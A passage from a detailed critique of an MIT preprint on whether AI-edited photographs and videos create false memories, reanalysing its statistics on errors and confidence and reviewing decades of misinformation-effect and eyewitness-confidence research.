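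The estimated effect of age is uncertain. The confidence interval for a 30-year age gap runs from 0.2 to 1.7 errors. The model also has eight coefficients, and correcting for that many tests would raise the P value for age to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even if the pattern is real, it does not establish the researchers' conclusion that younger people are more susceptible to AI-edited media. The regression predicts the total number of errors. To show greater susceptibility, the researchers would need to find that editing added more errors among younger participants than among older ones, and the preprint contains no such test. Younger participants may have swiped faster or paid less attention, in which case they would have made more errors in the control group too. When the researchers suggest other explanations, such as younger people's familiarity with AI filters, they assume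 that this simpler one is wrong. Familiarity with filters also did not predict errors in the model (P = 0.65).

Earlier research mostly points the other way. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025), a review of five decades of work on the misinformation effect that shares an author, Loftus, with the MIT study, reports that older adults accept misinformation more readily than young adults, probably because they have fewer cognitive resources for telling true details from false ones. Another review, *Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat*, reports that older people are consistently misled more often and do worse even on details that nobody has misled them about. But the conventional misinformation test mentioned earlier found practically no difference. Older adults in its first experiment accepted 61% of misleading details, and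 younger adults accepted 58%.

These results may conflict with MIT's less than they seem to. Studies of ageing and memory usually compare students with people in their seventies. In one experiment, which the stereotype-threat review uses as its illustration, the groups averaged about 20 and 76 years old. The MIT participants averaged 38, and few can have been over 65, so the study mainly compares young adults with middle-aged ones and provides very little evidence about the elderly.

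None of the other traits in the questionnaire significantly predicted errors. The researchers infer that anyone could form false memories from altered media, whatever their background or expertise.

That may be true, but these null results only weakly support it. The confidence interval for familiarity with AI filters is consistent with the most familiar participants making anywhere from 0.8 fewer errors to 1.3 more than the least familiar. As with age, the outcome in the model is total errors rather than the extra errors caused by editing, so a sceptical person might resist edited pictures quite well without the regression showing it.

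The systematic review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* also finds no definitive answer about who is vulnerable, but tentatively suggests that everyone is. Loftus and colleagues describe studies of Chinese students in which those with higher intelligence scores were harder to mislead. But they also report that people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in extraordinary detail, accepted misinformation as often as anyone else.

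### Errors in the preprint's reporting

The wrong ratio for surroundings is the most consequential slip in the preprint's results, because it is in the introduction and people will quote it. The others are mostly harmless:

- The P value for "unsure" answers appears as 8.246, which is impossible for a probability. The test statistic beside it corresponds to 0.8246.
- A P value of 0.0354 for confidence in false memories appears next to the statement "P>0.05", although the text correctly treats the result as significant.
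- The results use several thresholds for significance, including 0.05, 0.0167, 0.0071 and 0.005, without explaining the choice.
- The section on limitations gives the participants' ages as 18 to 100. The youngest was 20 and the oldest 73.
- The ratio for edited still pictures appears as 1.67, but the averages give 1.66.

In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Pataranutaporn and colleagues repeat the correct ratio of 2.05 and the description of four groups of 50, which is probably inexact. Anyone quoting a subgroup result should recalculate it from the percentages, whichever version they use. The main error counts hold up well when checked this way. The percentages, the questions per person and the inferred group sizes agree with one another, and the P values for the main tests match their test statistics.

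## What the study shows about confidence in false memories

The edited-video group made the most mistakes about the original photographs and was the most confident in its wrong answers, with an average rating of 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.5 in the control group. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call this misplaced confidence perhaps the most disconcerting of their results. But the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the mistakes, and much of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers scored confidence for people who had no false memories.

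| Group | Average confidence in wrong answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited-image (control) | 4.54 | 2.04 |
| Unedited-video | 4.38 | 2.22 |
| Edited-image | 5.03 | 1.09 |
| Edited-video | 5.41 | 1.45 |

On the researchers' scale, 4 means "neutral", 5 "somewhat confident" and 6 "very confident". Control participants averaged about halfway between neutral and somewhat confident, and the edited-video group averaged a little less than halfway between somewhat and very confident.

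The abstract expresses this difference as a ratio, 1.19. Ratios don't suit a scale like this one, because its lowest point is an arbitrary 1. If the researchers had numbered the same seven options from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given a ratio of 1.25. The difference of 0.9 points is easier to interpret.

People who saw edited pictures got fewer questions right, but the groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in correct answers (P = 0.17) or "unsure" ones (P = 0.87).

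### Which groups differed

The overall test for differences in confidence gave a P value of 0.035. In the pairwise comparisons, the edited-video group was significantly more confident in its errors than the control group (P = 0.014), the unedited-video group (P = 0.015) and the edited-image group (P = 0.024).

Participants in the edited-image group did not differ significantly from the control group in how confident they were in their false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their discussion that AI-edited images instilled a misplaced sense of certainty, but the study does not establish this for still images, which most of the press coverage describes.

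The edited-image group's average confidence is 0.49 points above the control group's, which is not a significant difference, while the smaller gap of 0.39 points between the edited-video and edited-image groups is significant. This can happen because the researchers' test compares ranks instead of averages. The published statistics imply an average rank of about 93 for the control group, 95 for the edited-image group and 121 for the edited-video group, where 1 is the least confident participant and 200 the most confident. The control and edited-image groups have almost the same average rank, and comparing them directly would give a P value of about 0.8. The control group's lower average confidence must therefore come mostly from a few people with very low scores.

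The same calculation shows that the three published P values are uncorrected, although the preprint describes them as corrected with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. That correction would raise them to between 0.045 and 0.047, so all three would only just remain significant. Under the Bonferroni correction, the smallest would be 0.083 and none would be significant. (The P values for the error counts seem to be uncorrected too, but they are so small that it makes no difference.)

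Another problem is that the primary analysis has seven outcomes: three counts of answers, three confidence averages and the weighted score. The preprint gives a significance threshold of about 0.007 beside two of the other results. That is 0.05 divided by seven, so it looks like a correction for seven tests. The overall result for confidence in false memories (p = 0.035) would miss that threshold by a wide margin. The results for wrong answers, correct answers and the weighted score would all meet it easily.

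### What the weighted score adds

The weighted score adds up the confidence ratings of a person's correct answers and subtracts those of the wrong ones. It differs greatly between groups, so it seems at first to provide separate support.

A hypothetical participant in the edited-video group might give five correct answers, with ratings of 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5; five wrong answers, with ratings of 6, 5, 5, 5 and 4; and two "unsure" answers. The correct answers add 27 points and the wrong ones subtract 25, for a score of 2. A typical control participant might give eight correct answers with ratings totaling 43, two wrong answers with ratings totaling 10, and two "unsure" answers, for a score of 33. Both scores are close to their group averages.

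The gap between these two people comes mostly from how many questions each got right, and confidence has little to do with it. If the first participant had been a full point less sure of every wrong answer, the score would have risen only from 2 to 7.

The same is true of the groups. Suppose that everybody in the study had given every answer the same confidence rating of 5.5. The weighted scores would then depend only on the number of correct and wrong answers, and they would come out almost exactly as the researchers reported them:

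| Group | Reported weighted score | Score if every rating were 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited-image (control) | 32.1 | 31.2 |
| Unedited-video | 24.8 | 22.8 |
| Edited-image | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Edited-video | 3.0 | 3.4 |

The differences in weighted score are highly significant (P = 0.00000001 overall, and 0.003 for edited against unedited still pictures), but they mostly repeat the finding about accuracy. They don't show that the edits made anyone more confident.

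### Participants with no false memories

The researchers could calculate a person's average confidence in their false memories only if that person had at least one. Control participants made few errors, and some probably made none. Pataranutaporn and colleagues do not explain in the preprint how they handled these people. They could have left them out of the confidence analysis, which would be the natural choice, or entered their confidence as zero.

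Recording a zero for someone who answered every question correctly would be misleading, because the lowest rating a participant could choose was 1 and that person has not expressed low confidence in a false memory. The control group made the fewest errors, so it would probably have more of these zeros than the edited groups, and they would lower its average.

Suppose that 43 of the 49 control participants made at least one error, that their average confidence in those errors was 5.17, and that the other six were counted as zeros. The average for all 49 would then be 43 × 5.17 ÷ 49, or 4.54, which is the published figure. Six zeros would be enough to make a control group that was nearly as confident as the edited-video group look much less confident.

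The standard deviations fit this explanation. They are about 2.0 and 2.2 in the two unedited groups, compared with 1.1 and 1.4 in the edited groups, and a few zeros among scores of around 5 would increase the spread in this way. The table below uses the number of zeros in each group that would bring its spread close to 1.2.

| Group | Assumed zeros | Average without them | Standard deviation without them |
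|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited-image (control) | 6 of 49 | 5.17 | 1.2 |
| Unedited-video | 8 of 50 | 5.22 | 1.2 |
| Edited-image | 0 of 51 | 5.03 | 1.1 |
| Edited-video | 1 of 50 | 5.52 | 1.2 |

These numbers of people with no errors are plausible. Given the average and spread of the error counts, one would expect about five such people in the control group, six in the unedited-video group and one in each of the edited groups.

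Some of the extra spread is expected because control participants made fewer errors, so each person's average rests on fewer ratings and is more affected by chance. But that might raise a standard deviation from 1.1 to perhaps 1.3, not to 2.0.

The significance tests also suggest that everybody received a confidence score, including anybody with no wrong answers. The overall statistic and the pairwise P values come from the same ranking, so they have to agree for the group sizes the researchers used. With all 200 participants included, the pairwise P values imply an overall statistic of 8.59, and the preprint reports 8.58. The same P values would imply about 8.8 if the 15 people in the table had dropped out, and about 9.7 if the researchers had ranked each wrong answer separately. All 200 people could instead have made at least one error, but this is unlikely because the control group averaged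 only 2.3.

The lab has also scored people this way before. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a chatbot experiment with a similar analysis. Every false memory received a confidence score of at least 1, but the control group averaged 0.475, which is possible only if people without false memories counted as zeros.

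The summary statistics make zero-scoring likely, but only the individual ratings or the analysis code could confirm it. Chan and colleagues have published both for their experiment, as have Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) for *Slip Through the Chat*, the lab's other chatbot study. The preprint of the photograph study has no link to data or code, and MIT Media Lab's project page lists none for it. The abstract of the study's 2025 conference version repeats the ratio of 1.19.

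### How much of the effect would survive

If the zeros in the table are about right, the difference between the edited-video and control groups shrinks from 0.88 points to 0.35, and the ratio from 1.19 to 1.07. A difference that small would probably not be significant in groups of this size (P would be around 0.1). The edited-image group would be slightly less confident in its errors than the control group.

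The comparison between the two edited groups is probably the most reliable, since almost everyone in both must have made at least one error. People who watched edited videos were about half a point more confident in their mistakes than people who saw edited stills. This may be a real effect of video. A moving bride could leave a more vivid impression than a still one, and people may take vividness as a sign that they remember something well. But this is one comparison out of several, and it does not test whether editing a photograph raises confidence.

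Even a real difference between the groups would be hard to interpret, because they were not rating the same kinds of mistake. About half of the edited-video group's errors were probably ordinary ones, like the control group's, and the rest were presumably based on a clear recent picture of the wrong thing. If the group was as confident in its ordinary errors as the control group was, the rest would need an average rating of about 6 to produce the group's overall figure. On that reading, the edits added a second kind of mistake, which people were "very confident" about, but did not make people more confident in general.

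That is speculative, but the researchers could test it by separating errors that match the edited picture from those that do not, or by comparing confidence question by question.

### When confidence is a guide to accuracy

In some ways, whether confidence still helps to separate true memories from false ones matters more than whether AI edits raise it. If people are usually unsure when they are wrong, a listener can discount the answers they are unsure of. Psychologists have studied the link between confidence and accuracy most closely in eyewitnesses who pick a suspect out of a police lineup.

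Many researchers long thought that a witness's confidence revealed little about accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) reanalysed the evidence in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* and concluded that, on a first, uncontaminated test of memory, highly confident adults are usually right and those who express low confidence are often wrong. For this to hold, the lineup should contain only one suspect, who should not stand out from the others. The officer running it should not know who the suspect is and should warn the witness that the offender may be absent. The witness should also state their confidence immediately, because it can easily change later.

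Feedback such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises witnesses' confidence in a mistaken identification by about one standard deviation, according to a meta-analysis that Wixted and Wells cite. It raises confidence less when the identification is correct, so it also makes confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Witnesses who receive it even misremember how sure they were when they made the identification, and those who deny that it influenced them are as affected as those who admit it.

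Wixted and Wells illustrate this with the case of Jennifer Thompson, who in the 1980s identified Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her. Thompson hesitated over the photographs for nearly five minutes before telling the police, "I think this is the guy." After they encouraged her, she became certain, and Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. Thompson later remembered being completely confident from the start.

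The MIT participants received no such feedback, and they rated their confidence right after each answer, as Wixted and Wells recommend. The published difference between the edited-video and control groups is about 0.5 standard deviations, and it would be about 0.3 without the suspected zeros. Both are well below the effect of a single encouraging remark in the lineup studies, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

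Other researchers have questioned how far the favourable conclusion extends. In a commentary described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argue that confidence can be informative even when the lineup is less than ideal. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, are more sceptical. They agree that low initial confidence is a warning sign but object to treating high initial confidence as more important than everything else in a case. They cite a finding that people who are poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident.

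They also dispute what old miscarriages of justice can teach us. Wixted and Wells write that most misidentified people whom DNA evidence later cleared were first identified with low confidence. Garrett, whose research they cite for this, co-wrote the reply. He had obtained the trial records for 161 such cases, and in only 34 of them did witnesses testify that they had been unsure at first. Many other cases had different warning signs, such as a witness who first picked somebody else. But hardly anyone recorded how confident witnesses were when they first identified someone, so the records cannot show how often an initially confident witness was wrong.

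Their objection most relevant to the MIT study is that contamination can happen before the first test. Loftus and her co-authors give the example of a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and then sees a man's police photograph in a newspaper report about a similar assault. The clerk decides he is the attacker and later picks him out of a lineup with high confidence. This is the clerk's first formal identification, but the newspaper has already influenced it. The MIT participants were in much the same position, since they saw the edited pictures before anyone asked what they remembered. The reassuring findings about first tests therefore don't apply to them.

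*Creating new memories that are quickly accessed and confidently held* (Loftus, Donders and colleagues, 1989) reports a misinformation experiment in which students saw slides of a man stealing money and a calculator from an office. They then read an account of the theft that got some details wrong, such as calling a hammer a screwdriver. In the version of the test that offered the false detail as an option, they chose correctly 68% of the time when the account had been neutral about that detail and 32% of the time when it had been misleading. Students were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong on the neutral items but not on the misleading ones, although the statistical evidence for this change was borderline (P = 0.06).

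In that experiment, too, many students had no wrong answers of a given type to rate, because each student answered only four critical questions. Loftus and colleagues pooled the results of about four students at a time, which left no empty categories to fill with zeros.

Later work reports similar findings. According to *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, earlier studies found that people report false details as confidently as true ones, and one group of researchers calls low accuracy with high confidence the "signature pattern" of misinformation. In two experiments from *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase*, misinformation weakened the link between confidence and accuracy but did not remove it. In the second experiment, people did little better than chance on misleading items at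 the four lower confidence levels, but substantially better at the highest.

The MIT results look broadly similar, at least for video. The preprint's text does not give average confidence in correct answers, but the weighted scores imply it was about 5.4 to 5.7 in every group. In the edited-video group, confidence in wrong answers was also about 5.4 or 5.5, so people were as sure of their mistakes as of their accurate memories. In the control group, the gap between the two was about 0.3 points if the suspected zeros are left out, and larger if the published average is right. The gap is small in both cases, and even people who saw nothing false were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

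However, averages are a crude way to examine this. The researchers have about 2,400 answers to the critical questions, each with a confidence rating. They could calculate how often people in each group were right when they chose 5, 6 or 7. That would show whether a "very confident" answer is less likely to be correct after someone has seen an edited picture. The calculation could also include people without false memories, because every answer would count once.

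## Why later information changes what people report

A participant who says the bride was not smiling may have lost the memory of her smile, may never have noticed it, or may remember both pictures and mix them up. The MIT study counts all three as false memories. Psychologists have argued about this ambiguity since the 1980s, because it affects nearly every study of the misinformation effect. The distinction matters in practice because a better question might bring back an original memory that survives, but not a detail that never entered memory.

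### The three-stage method

In a typical experiment on the misinformation effect, people witness an event, receive misleading information about it, and then take a memory test. Loftus and Palmer's 1974 car-accident study was an early version. According to an online textbook, Lumen Learning's *Problems with Memory*, 45 American college students watched films and estimated how fast the cars were going. A student's notes on the study, Coggle's *Loftus and Palmer 1974 Significance*, put the average estimate at 40.5 miles per hour when the question used the verb "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

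Someone who can't decide between 30 and 40 miles per hour might take the verb in the question as a hint and give a higher estimate without remembering the film any differently. Loftus and Palmer's second experiment is harder to explain that way. According to a 2025 history of the field by Loftus and colleagues, people who had heard "smashed" were more likely, a week later, to say they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none. Loftus and Palmer proposed that the film and the question had merged into a single memory.

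Loftus, Miller and Burns then tested memory with pictures instead of words in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory* (1978). In their first main experiment, 195 students watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun drives up to an intersection, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the corner and half saw a yield sign. They then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign (or, for other students, the yield sign). For about half of the students, the question named the wrong sign.

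After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, the students saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. Of those whose question had named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

The gap of 34 points overstates the harm from misleading information, because a question that names the right sign also helps people remember it. In their last experiment, Loftus and colleagues compared misleading information with none. People saw, for example, a pair of skis leaning against a tree, then read a description that either mentioned a shovel there or left the object out. They chose the right slide 55.3% of the time when the description was misleading and 70.8% of the time when it left the object out. This gap may also be smaller because the shovel someone imagines while reading may not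 look like the one in the test slide, whereas stop signs all look alike.

The choice of comparison also matters for the MIT study. Its control group saw the correct pictures a second time, so it was like the students whose question named the right sign. The difference of 12.5 percentage points between the control and edited-image groups therefore combines the harm done by the edits with the benefit of seeing the originals again. This is a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to keep an original photograph or an edited one, but it is too high as a measure of how much the edits damaged memory.

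Timing also made a difference in a 1978 experiment with 648 students. Loftus and colleagues gave some students the misleading question right after the slides and others just before the test, which took place between 20 minutes and a week later. Accuracy was 46% when the question came right after the slides and 31.5% when it came just before the test. In the MIT experiment, the edited pictures also came immediately before the test, but the memories were only minutes old.

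### Four explanations

Loftus initially proposed that the new detail alters the stored memory, so that a yield sign replaces the stop sign and the original is gone.

Alternatively, both memories may survive. The newer one may keep people from recalling the older one. Or people may remember a detail correctly but attribute it to the wrong occasion, which is called source confusion. For example, they may remember a yield sign from the questionnaire but think they saw it during the original event.

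Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson found evidence for source confusion in 1989. According to Nuest's *And That's the Way It Was?* (1993), the misinformation effect disappeared when the memory test had people choose among sources instead of answering "yes" or "no". Apparently people could tell where a detail came from but did not check until the test required it. Nuest cautions that Lindsay and Johnson presented the misleading text immediately after the event, while real witnesses may testify years later.

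People may also never have stored the original detail, so that the later information fills a gap instead of replacing a memory. Loftus and colleagues tested this in 1978 by showing the Datsun slides to 90 people and then asking them to fill in a diagram of the scene. Overall, 45% drew or named the right sign. When the diagram included a car near the corner to direct attention there, the figure was 60% for the stop sign and 52% for the yield sign. So at least half of the viewers probably stored the sign. Some of the rest may have stored it without drawing it, but others may have had no memory of it for the question to alter.

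Finally, people may remember what they saw but give the answer they think the researcher expects. Psychologists call the cues that suggest an expected answer demand characteristics. To test this explanation, Loftus and colleagues ran the experiment again, then told participants its purpose and asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 30 people who had read about the wrong sign, 17 had chosen it in the memory test. Only two of those 17 now correctly reported both signs. This makes it unlikely that most were trying to please the researchers, although some may have been reluctant to take back an answer they had just given.

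### How scores can fall when no memory changes

In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the standard experiment could not show that misleading information damages memory.

Suppose 100 people watch slides of a repairman using a hammer, and 40 of them remember the hammer. In the test, they choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. The 40 who remember choose correctly. The other 60 guess, and 30 of them are right by luck, so the group scores 70%.

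Another 100 people see the same slides but then read a text that mentions a screwdriver. Again, 40 remember the hammer and choose it. Suppose 30 of the other 60 remember the screwdriver from the text and choose that. The remaining 30 guess, and 15 of them are right, so this group scores 55%.

The score has dropped by 15 points, even though nobody has forgotten the hammer. The text affected only people who had no memory of the tool. Psychologists call this a response bias, a tendency to pick one answer for reasons other than memory of the event. The invented figures of 70% and 55% are almost exactly what Loftus and colleagues found with the skis and the shovel.

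The same reasoning works less well for the stop sign. A drop from 75% to 41% would require that only 16 people in 100 remembered the sign they saw, while 34 relied on the question and 50 guessed. But about half of the people in the drawing task produced the right sign shortly after seeing the slides. Some people could have forgotten the sign during the 20 minutes of reading, or remembered both signs and trusted the questionnaire over their own memory. Response bias could still be part of the explanation, but it would not be enough on its own.

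McCloskey and Zaragoza proposed a modified test that leaves out the misleading option. People who saw a hammer and read about a screwdriver choose between a hammer and a wrench, which appeared in neither the slides nor the text. Anyone who remembers only the screwdriver has to guess. If the text has damaged no memories, both groups score 70%. If it has erased the memory of the hammer for 20 of the 40 people who had it, 20 people in the misled group remember and 80 guess. That group then scores 60%.

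In six experiments, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between misled and control participants on this test. They found the usual misinformation effect when they used the standard test with the same slides. They concluded there was no evidence that misleading information impairs memory for the original event.

### The replies

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, accepted that this was plausible but doubted that the modified test was sensitive enough. In the hammer example, twenty people lost their memory of the hammer, but ten of them guessed correctly anyway, so the score fell by only ten points.

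Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, identified another weakness in the modified test. People can pass it by knowing what they did *not* see. Someone who has no idea whether there was a hammer may still be sure there was no wrench.

They therefore asked about each possibility separately. Seventy-two Stanford students watched McCloskey and Zaragoza's slides of the repairman working in an office. For some students, the slides showed a Coke can and a later text mentioned a 7-Up. These students then judged separate statements about a Coke, a 7-Up and a Sunkist, which had appeared in neither. Other students saw or read about different brands.

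Of the students who had read nothing misleading about the drink, 65% correctly said they had seen the Coke, compared with 43% of the misled students. Among the misled students, 62% said they had seen the 7-Up. Both groups rejected the Sunkist 76% of the time, which helps to explain why McCloskey and Zaragoza found so little difference. Tversky and Tuchin found that 19% of misled students accepted both the Coke and the 7-Up, so nearly half of those who still recognised the Coke also "recognised" the 7-Up. This is direct evidence that the two memories can coexist. Tversky and Tuchin thought that the misleading information mostly made the original memory harder to retrieve, but they could not rule out that it had overwritten the original in some people.

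McCloskey and Zaragoza answered that a student who remembers only the 7-Up might assume there was one can on the desk and deny having seen a Coke. Tversky and Tuchin replied that a cluttered office could easily contain two cans, and that students who remembered only the Coke would reject the 7-Up by the same logic. They also cited an experiment by Robert Belli, published in 1989, in which people answered only one question per item and those who had been misled still remembered the original much worse.

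Belli's design is the closest of these to the MIT test, which also has one question per picture. But it does not fully answer the objection, since a student who remembers a 7-Up can infer that there was no Coke, even if no one asks about the 7-Up. The objection is stronger for the MIT photographs, because a desk can hold two cans, but a bride in a photograph is either smiling or not. Anyone who remembers only the edited photograph has to get the answer wrong.

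Payne, Toglia and Anastasi (1994), in *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect*, analysed 44 comparisons from experiments that used the modified test. Only 14 were statistically significant on their own, but all 44 together showed a clear difference, with control participants 75.8% correct and misled participants 71.7%. McCloskey and Zaragoza's own six experiments fit this pattern, with averages of 74.5% and 71.5%. Payne and colleagues concluded that misleading information can impair memory.

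The drop was larger in studies that tested people after at least a day than in those that did everything in one session. Based on the figures Payne and colleagues list, it averaged 7.4 points in the delayed studies and 2.6 in the single-session ones. They caution that the two kinds of study also differed in other ways, and one difference seems to account for most of the gap. The five largest drops all come from two publications about children's suggestibility. Without those five, the average drop is 2.8 points in the delayed studies, 2.6 in the single-session ones and 2.6 overall.

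A drop of 2.6 points, doubled to allow for lucky guesses, would mean that the misleading information made the original memory unavailable to only about five people in every hundred. The standard test often shows a much larger effect, so most of that effect probably comes from something other than damage to the original memory.

### Where the dispute stands

Researchers are still working on this question. In *The misinformation effect* (2026), Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated the 1978 timing experiment online. Participants watched a car accident created in the video game Grand Theft Auto and, in a second session, read statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Those who read about the wrong traffic sign reported the right one less often, as in 1978.

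The team then repeated the experiment with four answer options and let participants bet points on their answers, to give them a reason to report what they really remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear. Wiechert and colleagues conclude that strategic answering explains some, but not all, of the usual effect.

In their third experiment, the misleading information came before the accident. Misleading information can overwrite or block a memory only if it comes afterwards, but if people report a false detail because it is more active in memory, they might do so whichever came first. There was no misinformation effect, which favours overwriting or blocking. However, Wiechert and colleagues warn that the reversed order may itself have produced the result. The experiment also doesn't distinguish overwriting from blocking. Loftus and colleagues said in 1978 that they couldn't do so either,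 because nobody can prove that a missing memory will never come back.

The largest review, *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, combines 480 studies with about 59,000 participants. The average effect is 0.735 on a scale similar to Cohen's d. The MIT study's effect was 0.83 for edited still pictures and 1.19 for edited videos, so the still pictures were about as misleading as the material typically used in this research. Results varied so widely between studies that the review suggests treating the misinformation effect as a group of related phenomena, produced by a mixture of memory changes and strategic answering.

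If that is right, psychologists were partly mistaken to look for a single correct explanation. It makes more sense to ask how much each explanation contributes to the results of a particular experiment.

### What could have produced the MIT errors

All four explanations could lead a participant to say that the smiling bride was not smiling, but they are not equally likely.

The simplest explanation is that many participants never noticed her expression during the short first viewing. If so, relying on the second picture would be sensible and would involve no change in memory.

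Source confusion is also likely. In the classic experiments, people saw slides and then read a text, so remembering a detail as a sentence gave them some clue to where it came from. In the edited-image group, both versions of the bride were still pictures, shown on the same kind of screen only minutes apart. Source confusion explains the video results less well, because a participant who remembers the bride moving should be able to work out that this came from the second set, yet the edited-video group made the most errors. Perhaps people remembered her face without the movement.

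A wish to please the researchers seems less important in the MIT study than in Loftus's 1978 study. Loftus's students read about the wrong sign in a questionnaire they had good reason to trust. The MIT participants knew that the second set of images had been filtered, and the questions were explicitly about the originals, so participants who wanted to please the researchers had little reason to describe the filtered versions.

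Some edits may have altered the stored memory, as the paper's title implies, but the results provide no specific evidence of that. People may not resist even the most obvious changes, such as a different time of day. Loftus (2025), in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*, discusses a study by O'Donnell and Chan that failed to replicate an earlier finding that people resist blatant misinformation.

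McCloskey and Zaragoza's arithmetic fits the still-picture results surprisingly well. The control group was right 78% of the time and the edited-image group 63%, not counting "unsure" answers. Suppose that in both groups, 41 of every 100 answers came from real memories of the first viewing, 15 from people who went by the second picture, and 44 from guesses, half of them right. The second picture was correct in the control group, so the score would be 41 + 15 + 22, or 78. It was wrong in the edited-image group, so the score would be 41 + 22, or 63.

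This calculation matches the published results exactly while assuming that no memories were altered. The same method reproduces the difference between the two video groups if 18 of every 100 answers followed the second set. The edits may still have affected memory, since other combinations of memory loss and guessing would also fit the data, but error rates like these can't establish that AI edits changed anyone's memory of the originals.

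Confidence ratings don't settle the question either. Tversky and Tuchin's misled students were about as sure of the false drink as other students were of the real one, and someone who clearly remembers the second picture could easily be confident but wrong about when they saw it.

The extra errors seem specific to the changed details. The null result on the 12 untouched photographs is evidence against general confusion about the whole set. Similarly, Tversky and Tuchin's misled students were no worse at rejecting the Sunkist.

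But all four explanations predict this. When both viewings show the same thing, participants answer correctly even if they confuse the two, or if they never noticed the detail the first time and rely on the second picture. There is also no false detail to overwrite the original, or to repeat to please the researchers. The untouched photographs therefore can't show what happened to the memories of the other 12.

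The study by Pataranutaporn and colleagues therefore shows that edited pictures changed what people reported about the originals. Whether the pictures "implanted" false memories depends on the definition of a false memory. The paper counts any wrong answer as one, and by that definition the pictures did implant them. If a participant must also feel that they remember the false detail from the first viewing, some of the wrong answers would probably qualify and others would not, but the test does not separate them.

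### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most useful change to the MIT experiment might be to ask participants, for each version of the bride, whether they saw it in the first set, the second set, both or neither. The existing question mentions the "original picture", but participants have no way to report that they remember an unsmiling bride from the second set.

The researchers could also use the modified test. If the original bride was smiling and the edited one was not, participants would choose between the smiling bride and, say, a crying one. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

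| What happened | Answer to the source question | Score on the modified test |
|---|---|---|
| The edit altered the memory | Puts the unsmiling bride in the first set | Lower |
| Both memories survive, but the participant mixed them up | Often puts each version in the right set | Unchanged |
| The participant never noticed the smile | Puts the unsmiling bride in the second set and the smiling one in neither | Unchanged |
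| The participant answered to please the researchers | Puts each version in the right set, if there is a reward for accuracy | Unchanged |

Blocking would also lower the score on the modified test if the participant still could not reach the original memory, so the test can detect that a memory has become unavailable but not that it has been erased. The test also suits some edits better than others. If a photograph taken at noon was edited to look like night, a third version could show the scene at sunset. But if the edit added a stop sign, someone who wrongly remembers the sign might choose a picture with any sign over the original, which has none.

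Both tests would need a different control group, one that either doesn't see the critical photographs a second time or sees them with the important detail covered. The present control group saw the smiling bride twice, so it would do better than the edited-image group on the modified test even if the edits had not harmed memory. The researchers might mistake that difference for memory damage.

They would also need many more people than the MIT study, which had about 50 in each group. If the true drop on the modified test is about 2.6 points, as in most of the earlier studies, and scores vary about as much as they did at MIT, an experiment would need roughly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. Showing each participant some photographs in edited form and others with the detail covered would reduce that number, because each person would serve as their own control.

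Testing people after a delay would also be informative, but the results would be harder to interpret. If people were only going by the picture they saw last, the effect should weaken as they forget that picture, but an altered memory would fade too. In a 1978 experiment, people who read the misleading question right after the slides scored well below chance on an immediate test and near chance after a week, when they had apparently forgotten both signs.

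For this reason, the researchers should separately vary the time between the first and second viewings and the time between the second viewing and the test. Loftus and her coauthors acknowledged in a footnote that this design would have been better for their own experiment. They explained that it would have required nearly three times as many students, and their colleagues were already upset at how fast they were using up the psychology department's supply. An online study like MIT's would not depend on that supply.

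## Doctored photographs and deepfakes as sources of false memory

The MIT study compares AI-edited pictures with unedited ones. None of its groups saw pictures retouched by hand or read a misleading sentence about the originals, so the results cannot show whether AI misleads people more than older methods do. Other psychologists have tested many of those methods, and a few have compared them with AI-made video.

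### Implanting a whole event

The MIT participants had all seen a wedding photograph, and the editing changed one detail of it. Other researchers have tried the harder task of making people remember an event that never happened.

The best-known attempt to implant a false memory is the "lost in the mall" experiment, which Loftus and Jacquie Pickrell published in 1995. They gave participants short written accounts of four childhood events. Three were true and came from relatives, and the researchers invented the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall. After two interviews, 25% of participants reported remembering the invented event. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite this figure along with the 35% from a larger 2023 replication, which they treat as support for the original result.

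Both figures need careful interpretation. Small children do get lost, and a relative may not know about every occasion, so some participants may have recalled a real event that resembled the invented one. Researchers also have to decide what counts as remembering. In a later article in *Psychological Science*, Kimberley Wade and others argue that studies should report false beliefs and false memories separately, because a person can accept that something happened without recollecting it. A single rate of 25% or 35% doesn't show how many people recollected the event and how many only believed it had happened.

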